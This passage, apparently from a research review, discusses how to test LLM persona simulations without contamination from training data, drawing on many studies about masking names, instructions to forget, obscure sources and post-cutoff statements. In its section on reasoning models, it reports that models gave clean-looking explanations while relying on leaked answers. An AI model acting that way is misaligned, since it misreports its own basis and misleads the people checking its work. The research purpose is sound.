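Peng and Chen acknowledge that their models may have recognised characters from the other names in the prompt. In one of their examples, Professor McGonagall asks Draco Malfoy, whose name is hidden from the model, about a flying lesson with Potter. The reply mentions Longbottom and his Remembrall, neither of which is in the question. These details may have come from the supplied profile, but a model trained on *Harry Potter* could have produced them without it.

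Hiding everyone's name works better, but not completely. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, asked three models to identify the source of 200 passages of about 312 words from novels, films and television series. With the original names, the models were right 94% to 98% of the time. After the researchers replaced all the characters' names with placeholders, other English names or Chinese names, the models still identified the source 22% to 58% of the time, depending on the model and the type of replacement.

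The effect on other tasks varied widely. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 32.0% at identifying the speaker in a television script, but only from 56% to 52% at judging a character's personality from a passage in a novel. Human readers did about equally well with the original and the replaced names, so the questions were still answerable. For the statesman, this suggests that hiding names would lower scores on "Which of these ministers wrote this?" much more than on "Was he stubborn?"

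The drop on the television scripts probably overstates verbatim memorization, because replacing a character's name keeps the model from using its general knowledge of the character as well as its memory of the script. With an unfamiliar name, the model has only a brief description and can't draw on what it has read about how the character talks.

Newer models can identify people from their unpublished writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single unsigned text and asked who wrote it, with no list of candidates and no web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,136 reviews that researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model could not have memorized the answers. It must have recognized the reviewers'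 style and interests from their other writing.

A model could therefore recognize the statesman by his prose even in a newly discovered letter. Rewriting the letters in neutral modern English would help only partly. Desai and colleagues found that models could still identify some authors from the content of texts that AI had paraphrased.

Recognition depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the writer. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer for 92% of stories by people it reported being very familiar with, and for none of the 91 stories by people unknown to it. Anonymization is therefore safest for the unpublished weaver, whose name would have given the model almost no information anyway, and least reliable for the statesman. It also seems to become less reliable as models improve. Fable 5.2 identified the usernames behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, a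 model less than two months older.

Subject matter alone can also narrow down the author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) showed models only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and asked which of five people had written it. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first in 42% of cases, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers and 20% for random guessing.

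The model's advantage shrank when the candidates were alike. When the four wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, its shortlist averaged 1.82 names and included the author 84% of the time. With the most closely matched candidates, its shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the author only about 51% of the time, no better than picking names at random. A model might therefore be unable to tell the statesman from his cabinet colleagues using a letter about tariffs, but it would easily identify him from one about refusing to sign a treaty and resigning over it.

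### How much to remove

A researcher could keep deleting details until no model recognised the statesman. In the original treaty letter, the trade minister tells his brother that he gave the weavers his word. With the names and places removed, a minister tells a relative that he gave some workers his word. A model that has read his biography could still recognise the story. After further cuts, a man tells somebody that he will not break a promise. No model could identify him from that, but the letter no longer mentions tariffs, the cabinet or the consequences of refusing, all of which a good judge of character would want to know.

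Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured the information lost by anonymizing financial texts. Models predicted credit rating downgrades significantly better from the original texts than from anonymized ones, and lookahead bias did not explain the difference. The masking had removed numbers and names that were legitimately informative, which changed how the models interpreted the remaining words. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of "slow and steady", which may be good news from a manufacturer and bad news from a technology firm.

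A large drop after anonymization is therefore as hard to interpret as a small one. If the statesman's simulation falls from 70% to 45%, the model may have lost access to what it had memorized about him, or it may have lost facts that any reader of his letters at the time would have had.

The researcher can learn more by asking the model to identify the person in each masked item. In an invented example, the model names the statesman for 50 of the 80 reserved letters. It answers 41 of those 50 correctly, and 15 of the other 30. The overall score is still 70%, but it combines 82% on letters the model recognised with 50% on letters it did not.

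The 50% is a better estimate of what the model can do with an unknown politician's letters, although the two groups of letters may differ in difficulty. It may also include some recall, because the model may have associated a letter with the right events even if it couldn't give a name when asked.

### Instructions to forget

Sarkar and Vafa got their COVID-19 result with a prompt that already told the model to forget. When they deleted that instruction, the share of forecasts that mentioned the disease rose from 6.8% to 12.2%, so the instruction had prevented a little under half of the visible leaks.

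Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested such instructions on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Every model could have seen the answers to 201 of the questions, which became known before the earliest knowledge cutoff, but none could have seen the answers to the other 276, which became known after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only information from before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the answers became known. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

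The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives something a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models did far better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, with 91% closed for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress. That is discouraging for simulations of politicians, whose best-known decisions are heavily reported political events.

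One question was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was supposed to know nothing of events after January 1, 2023, gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession. A similar question, whose answer it could not have read, was whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025. The model gave a probability of 67% based on the usual rate of new signatures, and no country signed.

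### Clean explanations, leaked answers

The NATO explanation is unusual because the leak is visible. When the researchers had the models write out their reasoning under the instruction, an automated audit found that more than 98% of the explanations mentioned nothing after the cutoff. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 94% of a sample of 36. Yet writing out the reasoning barely changed the gap between earlier and later questions.

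The three reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, gave explanations that were slightly more consistent and slightly freer of later facts than those of the six ordinary models. But their remaining gap was larger, at 0.086 compared with 0.064 for the ordinary models. With written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067.

Li, Wang and colleagues think that training for both correct answers and compliant reasoning teaches models to construct an acceptable argument for an answer they already know. They did not test this directly, and with only three reasoning models, the difference could also reflect how much each model had memorized. Either way, a method that looks for later facts in the written reasons, like the claim-by-claim leakage score, would find little wrong with most of these answers.

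The researchers checked in several ways whether the later questions were harder. Predictions that human forecasters made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, so people found the two groups about equally difficult.

The researchers also compared two models on the same questions, whose answers became known in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered those months, and GPT-5.1's stopped before them. Both models had the same instruction to use nothing after the start of 2023. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. A forecaster who always gave about 63% to the correct answer would score 0.136, and one who always gave about 55% would score 0.204. On questions that neither model could have read about, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek was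 not the better forecaster in general.

Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from training on news from the weeks before each answer became known, rather than on the answer itself. The instruction should have ruled out that news as well. Each model's accuracy also dropped sharply at its own cutoff, which is hard to explain by a general change in question difficulty.

If a simulation of the statesman on the eve of the cabinet vote gives a thoughtful speech that never mentions his resignation, the speech is no evidence that the model's knowledge of the resignation did not influence it.

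### Better-worded instructions

Other researchers have tried to write better prompts. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions to forget on factual, semantic and counterfactual questions, and reports that they show both potential and limitations. In the counterfactual questions, the knowledge to be forgotten is only causally related to the answer. For example, a model told to forget everything after 1884 might be asked who will be trade minister in 1886. It has to set aside both the successor's name and the resignation that created the vacancy.

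*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that better prompt wording helps. It introduces two recall-based prompts, Self-Recall and Question-Recall, and tests them with three models on three existing question sets. The prompts consistently beat direct answering and ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gains on counterfactual questions. On a new set of historical events with several cutoffs, using Self-Recall before Question-Recall worked best.

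These results show that wording matters and that other prompts can do better than simple instructions. But a model may still score higher because it is better at imitating someone in 1884, while still knowing what happened later.

Jiang and Ferraro found a smaller example of the same problem when they told models to identify speakers in television scripts from personality and relationships, without retrieving the lines from memory. Accuracy fell by about 10%, much less than when they changed the names. Telling the models to rely only on memory barely changed their accuracy, which suggests that the models used memory by default.

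### A respondent who has never heard of the product

Forecasts have correct answers, so researchers can measure leakage by accuracy. Many persona simulations produce opinions, which can't be scored as correct or incorrect. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* introduces a way to detect leaked knowledge in ratings by comparing real things with invented ones.

The researchers simulated survey respondents who know little about a subject and asked them to rate obscure real items, such as supplements, household chemicals and brands, on a scale from 1 to 7. For each real item, they invented another with a similar name, pairing psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any invented item that one of the models claimed to recognise. A model's general way of answering should affect both ratings equally, so a difference between them suggests that the model knows something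 about the real item.

In the main condition, the prompt stated that the respondent had never heard of the item. When the researchers asked two of the models whether the respondent knew it, neither answered yes to any of 96 questions. Yet across five models from OpenAI and Google, respondents still rated real items with favourable reputations 0.324 points higher than their twins. The difference ranged from 0.188 to 0.407 across the models.

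The average difference for items with unfavourable reputations was 0.077, too small to distinguish from zero, but it combined two opposite effects. Respondents rated harmful household chemicals 0.565 points lower than their twins on a scale about hazards, and rated brands with bad reputations 0.631 points higher than their twins on a scale about willingness to buy. Knowledge of the facts may have lowered the chemicals' ratings, while mere familiarity may have raised the brands'.

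The invented names were not perfect matches, and some carried hints of their own. Even without a persona, models rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than those of unfavourable ones. The study also has no human comparison. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to "Psyllyer humb" because "husk" is an ordinary word that suggests a grain. The differences are therefore evidence of leakage, but not an exact measure of it.

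A researcher could adapt the design to the statesman by setting the simulation two years before the vote, when nobody had proposed the treaty. The researcher would describe the real treaty in one conversation and, in another, an invented treaty with the same terms but a different country. If the response to the real treaty is much more negative than the response to the invented one, pretraining data about the statesman's later history with the real treaty has probably affected the answer, even if the output includes a denial of having heard of either.

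### What a simulated Darwin treats as true

Historical figures believed things that we now know to be false, which makes it possible to look for leaked knowledge inside the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied fifteen personas, ten of them historical figures such as Charles Darwin and the rest typical members of an era. For each persona, they paired false statements the person would have believed with false statements on similar subjects that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, but would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

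They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether a model treats a sentence as true, based on the numbers the model computes while processing it. A typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. When they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each person's voice, it took on the characters almost perfectly. But the scores of the outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05, so the model still treated Darwin's mistakes, for example, as false.

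This affected how the simulation responded to challenges. The researchers had the model assert a claim in character and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended outdated beliefs 14.2% of the time and claims that were true both then and now 64.9% of the time. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the simulated Darwin asserts that the aether carries light, then, when challenged, says he is "no physicist" and should not have spoken with such certainty.

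The real Darwin died in 1882, when most physicists accepted the aether, so the challenge should not have troubled him much. He was also modest about his knowledge outside biology and might have given way to any expert. But modesty cannot easily explain why the simulations defended true claims more than four times as often as outdated ones. Knowledge from after his death is the more likely reason.

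The simulations of the researchers were more likely to defend claims that scored higher on the truth probe. The rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above it. Fourteen of the fifteen personas showed this pattern, but the score only weakly predicts whether a simulation will defend any single claim, and the probe may partly measure how plausible a claim sounds.

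More intensive training, using a method called Open Character Training, produced different results. The researchers wrote a short statement of each person's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. The resulting Llama models defended outdated beliefs 62% of the time. They also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, and their truth-probe scores for the outdated beliefs rose by 0.124.

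A simulation trained in this way would be better at arguing like a person of its time. But a held-out test requires the model to lack the knowledge, and the training does not establish that the knowledge is gone. The probe scores moved only a small part of the way from false to true, and the models still gave up the outdated beliefs in more than a third of the challenges. The study also concerned general beliefs about the world, such as the aether, and did not test whether the same training would keep a simulated statesman from using a biographer's account of how he voted.

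## Do obscure and unpublished sources give a clean test?

Neither hiding names nor telling a model to forget removes what it learned in training. Some researchers instead choose texts or people unlikely to appear in the training data. They can test a famous person on unpublished papers, such as the statesman's 600 letters that exist only in manuscript. They can also choose an author whose books survive in libraries but whom hardly anyone quotes, or recruit a private person who shares old messages or sits for an interview.

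| Source | What the model is unlikely to have | What it may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished papers of a famous person | Memory of the exact words | Knowledge of the events, the person's reputation, and whatever biographers took from the papers |
| Books by a little-read author | Strong memory of the text, or much commentary on it | The text itself, from a scanned copy |
| Messages or interviews from a private person | Any reading about the person | Knowledge of how similar people usually answer |

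### Unpublished letters of a famous person

An unpublished letter can still be online, because many archives post photographs of their manuscripts with transcriptions. Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Unlocking the Archives* when testing how well models transcribe old handwriting. Google's Gemini refused to transcribe nearly every document they tried from well-known collections at McGill, Harvard and the University of Michigan. The stated reason was "recitation", Google's label for output that might reproduce training data.

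Error rates on these early test documents were several standard deviations lower than on a set the team later built from its own research photographs. Exposure to the early documents in pretraining probably explains much of the difference, but the new set also included blurry and badly lit pages.

The new set has fifty pages written between 1761 and 1827. As far as the team knows, none has been online, and the team keeps them private so that they stay useful for testing future models. Even so, one version of Gemini refused one of the documents about once in 30 tries. That document contains a notary's legal formula that also appears in similar documents on a local history website.

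Keeping a page offline does less to prevent contamination when its writer is famous, because historians read unpublished letters in archives and write about them. A biographer may have quoted the best sentence of a statesman's manuscript letter, and the archive's online catalogue may summarise the rest in a line.

Even if no historian has read a man's letter, his biographies already describe his views on subjects such as promises and tariffs. If a simulation of him correctly predicts that he would keep his word to a shipbuilder, it may only be repeating his reputation. The most informative unpublished letters are those that would have surprised his biographers, such as one in which he breaks a promise. A test made up only of such letters would be unfairly hard, but a simulation that does well on the other letters and fails on these is probably relying on reputation.

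### Missing events in forgotten lives

An archive of obscure people allows a cleaner test, especially if the researcher can search the model's training data for it. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical Confabulation*, which tested whether models could suggest plausible events in the lives of people whom archives had neglected. They used the Black Writing and Thought Collection, 20,686 documents dating from the early 1700s to modern times. They describe it as mostly unpublished but acknowledge that much of it had already appeared in print. The less accessible part includes interviews and trial transcripts.

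They searched OLMo-2's published training data for every sentence in the collection, and treated any document with at least 100 matches as part of that data. They removed 4,499 documents this way, just over a fifth of the collection but about half of its text.

The threshold of 100 matches makes long documents much more likely to count as read. If a 40-sentence letter appeared in full in two training documents, it would have only 80 matches and be classed as unread, unless some of its sentences also appeared elsewhere. Documents classed as read were on average over three times as long as those classed as unread, so some short documents that OLMo-2 had read may have stayed in the test.

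As a check, Sui and colleagues gave OLMo-2 the first 20 sentences of 500 documents of each kind and had it continue them. Its continuations were slightly closer to the real text for the documents classed as seen in training (0.301 compared with 0.278, on a scale where 1 means the same words). This is consistent with the model having seen those documents, but they may also contain more stock sentences, which are easier to predict.

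From the remaining documents, they chose 156 people whose names occurred fewer than 100 times in the training data. OpenAI's o3 model read the documents about each person and wrote a timeline of one-sentence events, usually about six. The researchers then hid one event and asked a model to fill it in, given its date and the rest of the timeline. For example, a timeline might show a teacher joining a school in 1921 and speaking at a union meeting in 1924, and the model would have to infer what she did in 1923. An answer counted as correct if a program that compares stories rated it close enough to the real event.

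Most models scored below 50%. The highest scores were 59.7% for GPT-5-chat and 58.8% for OLMo-2-7B, each with the model's most favourable of seven prompts and a hint about the type of event. With its least favourable prompt and no hint, OLMo-2-7B scored 20.2%, so the wording of the prompt mattered more than most of the differences between models.

If the other models had memorized information about these people, they should have beaten OLMo-2 models of similar general ability. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 1.2 points higher on average than five such models, with a confidence interval from 3.3 points lower to 5.7 points higher. OLMo-2-7B scored 4.1 points lower on average than Llama 3.1 8B, and lost to it in 12 of 14 comparisons. Overall, Sui and colleagues found no significant advantage for the models whose training data they could not search, but the confidence interval does not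 rule out a small one. No OLMo-2 model was close enough to GPT-5-chat in general ability for a fair comparison, so GPT-5-chat's lead could come from greater ability or from text about these people in its training data.

The results by type of event are more useful for persona simulation. Models were right 44.8% of the time about jobs and appointments, but only 24.9% about beliefs, opinions and changes of mind, which persona simulations usually have to predict. The models with unsearched training data also had their largest lead over OLMo-2 on jobs (8 points without the hint) and their smallest on beliefs (2.4 points). Their training data may have included biographical facts about some of these people. But the groups were not matched for ability, and the OLMo-2 group included a very small model.

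### Books that few people quote

*Speak, Memory* found that models remember a book best when it is quoted often on the web, which suggests testing on rarely quoted books. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. They began with a random selection from Harvard's Institutional Books collection, rejected well-known and frequently quoted authors, and then searched for writers the selection had missed, including women and people published in Bombay and Tokyo, ending up with 187 texts.

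To find out whether models had memorized the books, the researchers hid obscure names in passages from 16 of them and asked four models to fill the gaps. The models got none right in 240 tries. When the researchers offered multiple-choice answers instead, a model's success with a book's names had almost no correlation (−0.014) with its success on test questions about the same book.

These results are good evidence against verbatim memorization, but they don't show that the models never trained on the books. Developers can use Institutional Books for training, and Underwood and colleagues think it is now too late to create a test of the past that nobody could have trained on. They publish only a sample of their questions and suggest that researchers who train their own models exclude the tested volumes.

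One of their questions is about Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist who published a history of education in India in 1922. The model has to answer as Basu would when asked how central the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education there. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way. One of the wrong answers, from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. A model that was not trained on Basu's writing could still choose the right answer because the prompt calls him a nationalist. The question is a fair test of historical context, but a right answer is weak evidence that the model can simulate Basu in particular.

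### A schoolgirl's diary

*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes a diary that almost no one has read. Its author, whom Sand calls Setsuko S., was a 16-year-old Japanese student who moved to the countryside in a wartime evacuation and worked in an airplane factory. On 20 August 1944 she wrote about newspaper reports of civilian suicides in the Battle of Saipan, and hoped to be no weaker than the women who had died there. Her family privately printed the diary in 2019, and it is not online. Sand, a historian at Georgetown University, translated an excerpt for his students.

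In spring 2026 a strange misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a chatbot had acquired his translation. He asked three chatbots what Setsuko had said about Saipan. She never went there, but Gemini described her as a typist on the island whose pride turned to disillusionment. It also gave her diary an opening line from a Japanese soldier's diary that is widely quoted online. ChatGPT invented quotations. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no widely known public record of the diary.

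Sand took the inventions as a sign that Gemini and ChatGPT had not been trained on his translation. He is probably right, although a model can also invent an answer about a text it was trained on but fails to recall. The inventions also show how a model can misrepresent a person when it has information only about the setting. Gemini repeated the most familiar story about Saipan and got her feelings nearly backwards.

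Setsuko would therefore be a good subject for a persona test, but a high score might still tell us little about her. If the prompt gave her age and the date and said that a teacher would read the diary, a model could predict a patriotic entry from its general knowledge of wartime Japan. A researcher could check for this by comparing the model's answers with her classmates' diaries as well as her own. Such school diaries were common, though few have been published. If the answers match the classmates' entries as closely as they match hers, the model is simulating a typical schoolgirl of 1944.

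The diary has also become less obscure, because Sand's article, published online on 27 August 2026, quotes its sentence about the women of Saipan. Training data collected after that date may include the quotation, so a researcher testing newer models should leave that entry out.

### People who supply their own words

Private volunteers' messages are very unlikely to be in the training data, and people who know the volunteers can judge the results.

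For the Individual Turing Test, Guo and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and an archive of 72,652 messages to build five simulations of a volunteer, which they tested with 30 questions about daily life and 30 about opinions. The volunteer's friends preferred the real answers to those of every simulation, but strangers did not. Fine-tuning mainly helped with the volunteer's style, and retrieval with opinions. Among the simulations, the friends preferred those that combined the two methods. Retrieval with fine-tuning beat retrieval alone in 69% of pairings.

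In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) also found that fine-tuning helped. In blind conversations, participants mistook fine-tuned models with a memory system for the real person 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the best prompt-only method.

A comparison with friends who imitate the person is harder to pass than a comparison with chance. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) simulated the paper's lead author with Gemini 1.5 Pro, using an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations, a personality test and a short autobiography. Friends and colleagues chatted with the simulation and with another friend pretending to be him, and picked the simulation as the real person in seven of ten rounds. When they chatted with the simulation and the man himself, they picked him in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from guessing.

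In an earlier version of the game without AI, even people who knew each other well identified the right friend in only 17 of 30 rounds. The chats were about invented problems, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged questions about shared memories. The game therefore tests how much a simulation sounds like someone more than how well it predicts that person's decisions.

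*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used a larger sample of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, and the researchers put the whole transcript in a model's prompt. The model then predicted that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

The simulations chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a normalized accuracy of 85%. Simulations given only each person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalized accuracy of 71%, so general knowledge about similar people accounted for most of the score. The interview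 added 14 points, which is a fairly clean estimate because the model can't have read about most of these people.

Answers can still leak through the prompt. In a 2026 revision that used Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave the model a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Researchers testing whether a simulation can predict new opinions should score these groups of questions separately.

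The revision also tested behaviour in games with real money, such as choosing how much to share with a stranger. No prompt-based simulation predicted a person's choices more closely than guessing the average choice for every player. Similarly, a simulation of a statesman based on even a long, candid interview may predict his opinions much better than what he would do when his office was at stake. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that the interview study did not test live conversation, the judgement of people close to the participants, or change over a long period.

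### When there is too little material

A model may score higher on a famous person than on an obscure one because its pretraining data included text about the famous person. But famous people also tend to leave more papers, and the extra material can raise the score even if pretraining doesn't.

How much it helps to have more of a person's data depends on the test. Guo and colleagues found that their best simulation's wording got closer to the volunteer's as they added up to about eight years of messages, and then stopped improving. Park and colleagues found a much smaller effect on survey answers, where removing 80% of each interview lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

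A researcher can estimate the effect by giving the famous person's simulation less material. Suppose a customs clerk left only 32 letters that can go into a prompt, while the statesman left 320. These scores are invented:

| | No letters | 32 letters | 320 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statesman | 55% | 62% | 70% |
| Clerk | 40% | 48% | He left too few |

The 22-point gap between the statesman's 70% and the clerk's 48% overstates the effect of pretraining, because 8 of those points disappear when the statesman's simulation gets only 32 letters. The other 14 are close to the 15-point gap that existed before the model saw any letters, so they probably come from pretraining text about the statesman or from easier questions. The 32 letters raised the two scores by almost the same amount, 7 points for the statesman and 8 for the clerk.

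Without the column for 32 letters, the researcher would have overstated the effect of memory. The researcher could also make the opposite mistake and conclude from a poor score for the clerk's simulation that the model had never read about him. The model may have read a local history that mentions him but have too few letters to answer the questions well.

### Choosing a source

Before testing on an obscure or unpublished source, a researcher should be able to answer four questions.

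1. Where has the source been? A letter in a family's attic is safer than one in a public reading room, and a letter in a subscription database is less safe than either. The test itself can also expose the source, because the researcher has to send the text to the company that runs the model. Humphries and colleagues checked that the providers' terms barred them from keeping the pages or training on them.

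2. When did someone digitise it? The date that matters is when a scan or transcription first went online, which may be decades after the archive acquired the paper. If that date is before the model's knowledge cutoff, the researcher should assume that the model has read the document. The answer can change with each new model, so published results should give both dates.

3. Who has quoted or described it? Biographies, journal articles, auction listings and archive catalogues can all reveal what a letter contains. A search for its distinctive phrases will find quotations, but finding summaries requires a search for the events and people it mentions. The researcher's own earlier articles count too, as Sand's does for the diary.

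4. What will it be compared with? An unpublished letter by the statesman needs a printed letter from the same months on a similar subject, to show how much publication helps, and an unpublished letter by a colleague, to show how well the model does without his reputation. Simulations of different people should get the same amount of material. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in the novels of Cormac McCarthy, offers another kind of control. It pairs passages that scholars have already discussed with imitations that another model wrote minutes before the test, each with a planted allusion. No model can have read those imitations, so finding the allusion takes analysis of the text. An imitation of the statesman's letters could likewise show whether a model can recognise his reasoning in a new text, but only a real letter can show what he decided.

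## Do statements made after the training cutoff give a clean test?

Unlike the statesman, a living person keeps making new statements that researchers can use to test a simulation. Suppose a language model is released in May 2026 and a regional bank fails that September. The current finance minister tells a radio interviewer that the government will repay savers in full and let the shareholders lose everything. A researcher can build a simulation of her from interviews she gave before May, ask it the interviewer's question, and use her September answer as the held-out text.

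Her answer could not have been in the training data, because she had not yet given it. Nor could newspaper summaries of it, or any profile of her that drew on the bank affair. Using an answer given after the cutoff prevents all these kinds of contamination, whereas hiding her name would prevent some of them at best. The researcher also has no reason to hide what the model learned about her before May, since a forecaster may fairly use it.

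*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) calls predicting new data the most direct test of whether simulations work outside their training data, but it found only three studies that had tried this. One used GPT-3, whose training data ended in October 2019, to simulate American liberals and conservatives during the COVID-19 pandemic. The simulated groups expressed the same views on vaccine mandates, masks and lockdowns that the real groups later held. The result is impressive, although the average opinion of a large political group is probably easier to predict than the words of one minister.

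This test has no equivalent for dead people, because even a newly discovered letter by the statesman would concern events his biographers have already described. A good score for the minister would also be no evidence that the method works for someone the model has never read about.

### Which date counts

The design depends on knowing when the model's training data ended. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn researchers against relying on it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The cutoff is meant to tell users when answers become unreliable, and it does not guarantee that the training data contains no later text. Companies may also define it differently, and Mistral does not give one for some of its models.

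Paleka and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it knew of no public record of a meeting. When they added to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly replied that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. Officials had announced that meeting only on 8 November. They cannot confirm a leak, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October and the model might have guessed the date. But the first reply did not prove that the model lacked the information, since changing one line of the prompt reversed it.

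In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tried to measure when models' knowledge actually ends. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025, then hand-picked 1,713 that people could not have answered reliably before the news broke. They put each model's answers in date order, scored them from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the dates when the average score dropped.

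| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer when asked | Dates when scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021 and April 2022 |

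GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores did not reach their lowest level until seven months after its stated cutoff, so a researcher who trusted that date could have tested a model of the minister on interviews covered in its training data. Trusting the stated date would do little harm with GPT-OSS-120B, because its knowledge of events had declined long before then. One date may not be enough for a model like Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues think this pattern may reflect separate stages of training.

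The measured cutoff also depends on the questions. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing on facts from after mid-2021. On Pęzik's news questions, the same model's scores first dropped in February 2023 and dropped again that September. Meta gives the model's cutoff as December 2023. A likely explanation for the difference between the two tests is that many articles retell a news event, while few repeat a particular month's exchange rate. The minister's remarks on national radio may be more like news, and her remarks to a parliamentary committee more like exchange rates. A drop in scores shows when a model stops answering one kind of question well, but its training data may still include later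 text.

Asking the model which answers it knows is no better. Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 several possible values for each fact and had it pick one and label its answer as known or guessed. It labeled 38% of the facts as known. When it only had to pick the value, it got 76% right on a set that excluded easily guessed facts, where chance was about 27%. Even on facts it had labeled as guesses, it was right 61% of the time. For example, it labeled its answer for Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as a guess but picked 55.51, which was exactly right. A researcher who kept only the questions that a model labeled as guesses would keep many whose answers it had memorized.

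### Later text in post-training

Pretraining may end on the stated date while other training continues. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview that solved every theory problem from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, five times out of five. Google gives the model's cutoff as January 2025 and the exam took place on 21 July 2025, so the test was clean by the stated cutoff.

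Huang considers that conclusion too optimistic. Pretraining is so expensive that developers commonly build several released models on one pretrained model, each with its own further training, called post-training. The stated cutoff usually describes the pretraining data. Post-training uses high-quality reasoning problems, which could include some published after the cutoff. Google released the model on 19 February 2026, seven months after the exam, and Huang thinks contamination was possible from the test's publication until the model's release.

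There is good evidence that the model's skill was real. While checking the exam, it found errors in the problems and official solutions. Huang could find no mention of these errors online, and the model would not have found them by reciting the official solutions. But we can't tell from the score alone how much exposure contributed.

Developers have less reason to train on a minister's radio interview than on physics problems. Smaller amounts of news can still reach a model through post-training, which also uses people's preferences between answers. Paleka and colleagues note that developers may collect these preferences after the cutoff. If users in March 2026 asked a chatbot about the minister's new budget rule and rated its replies, the next model might learn that the rule exists without being trained on anything she said about it. A search of the pretraining data would not find this outcome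 knowledge.

### What the prompt and the search engine give away

A model can also receive later information during the test. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Anyone who used the app to simulate a US senator on the eve of the 2024 election would have unknowingly given the model the result. Researchers can avoid this by using the developer's API, where they write the system prompt themselves.

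Web search is a more obvious leak, and the simplest fix is to turn it off. Huang could not test Gemini 3 Deep Think because the app had no way to do this, as far as Huang knew. A simulation of the minister may also need some recent news, since she knew in September that the bank had failed, and a model released in May would lack that information.

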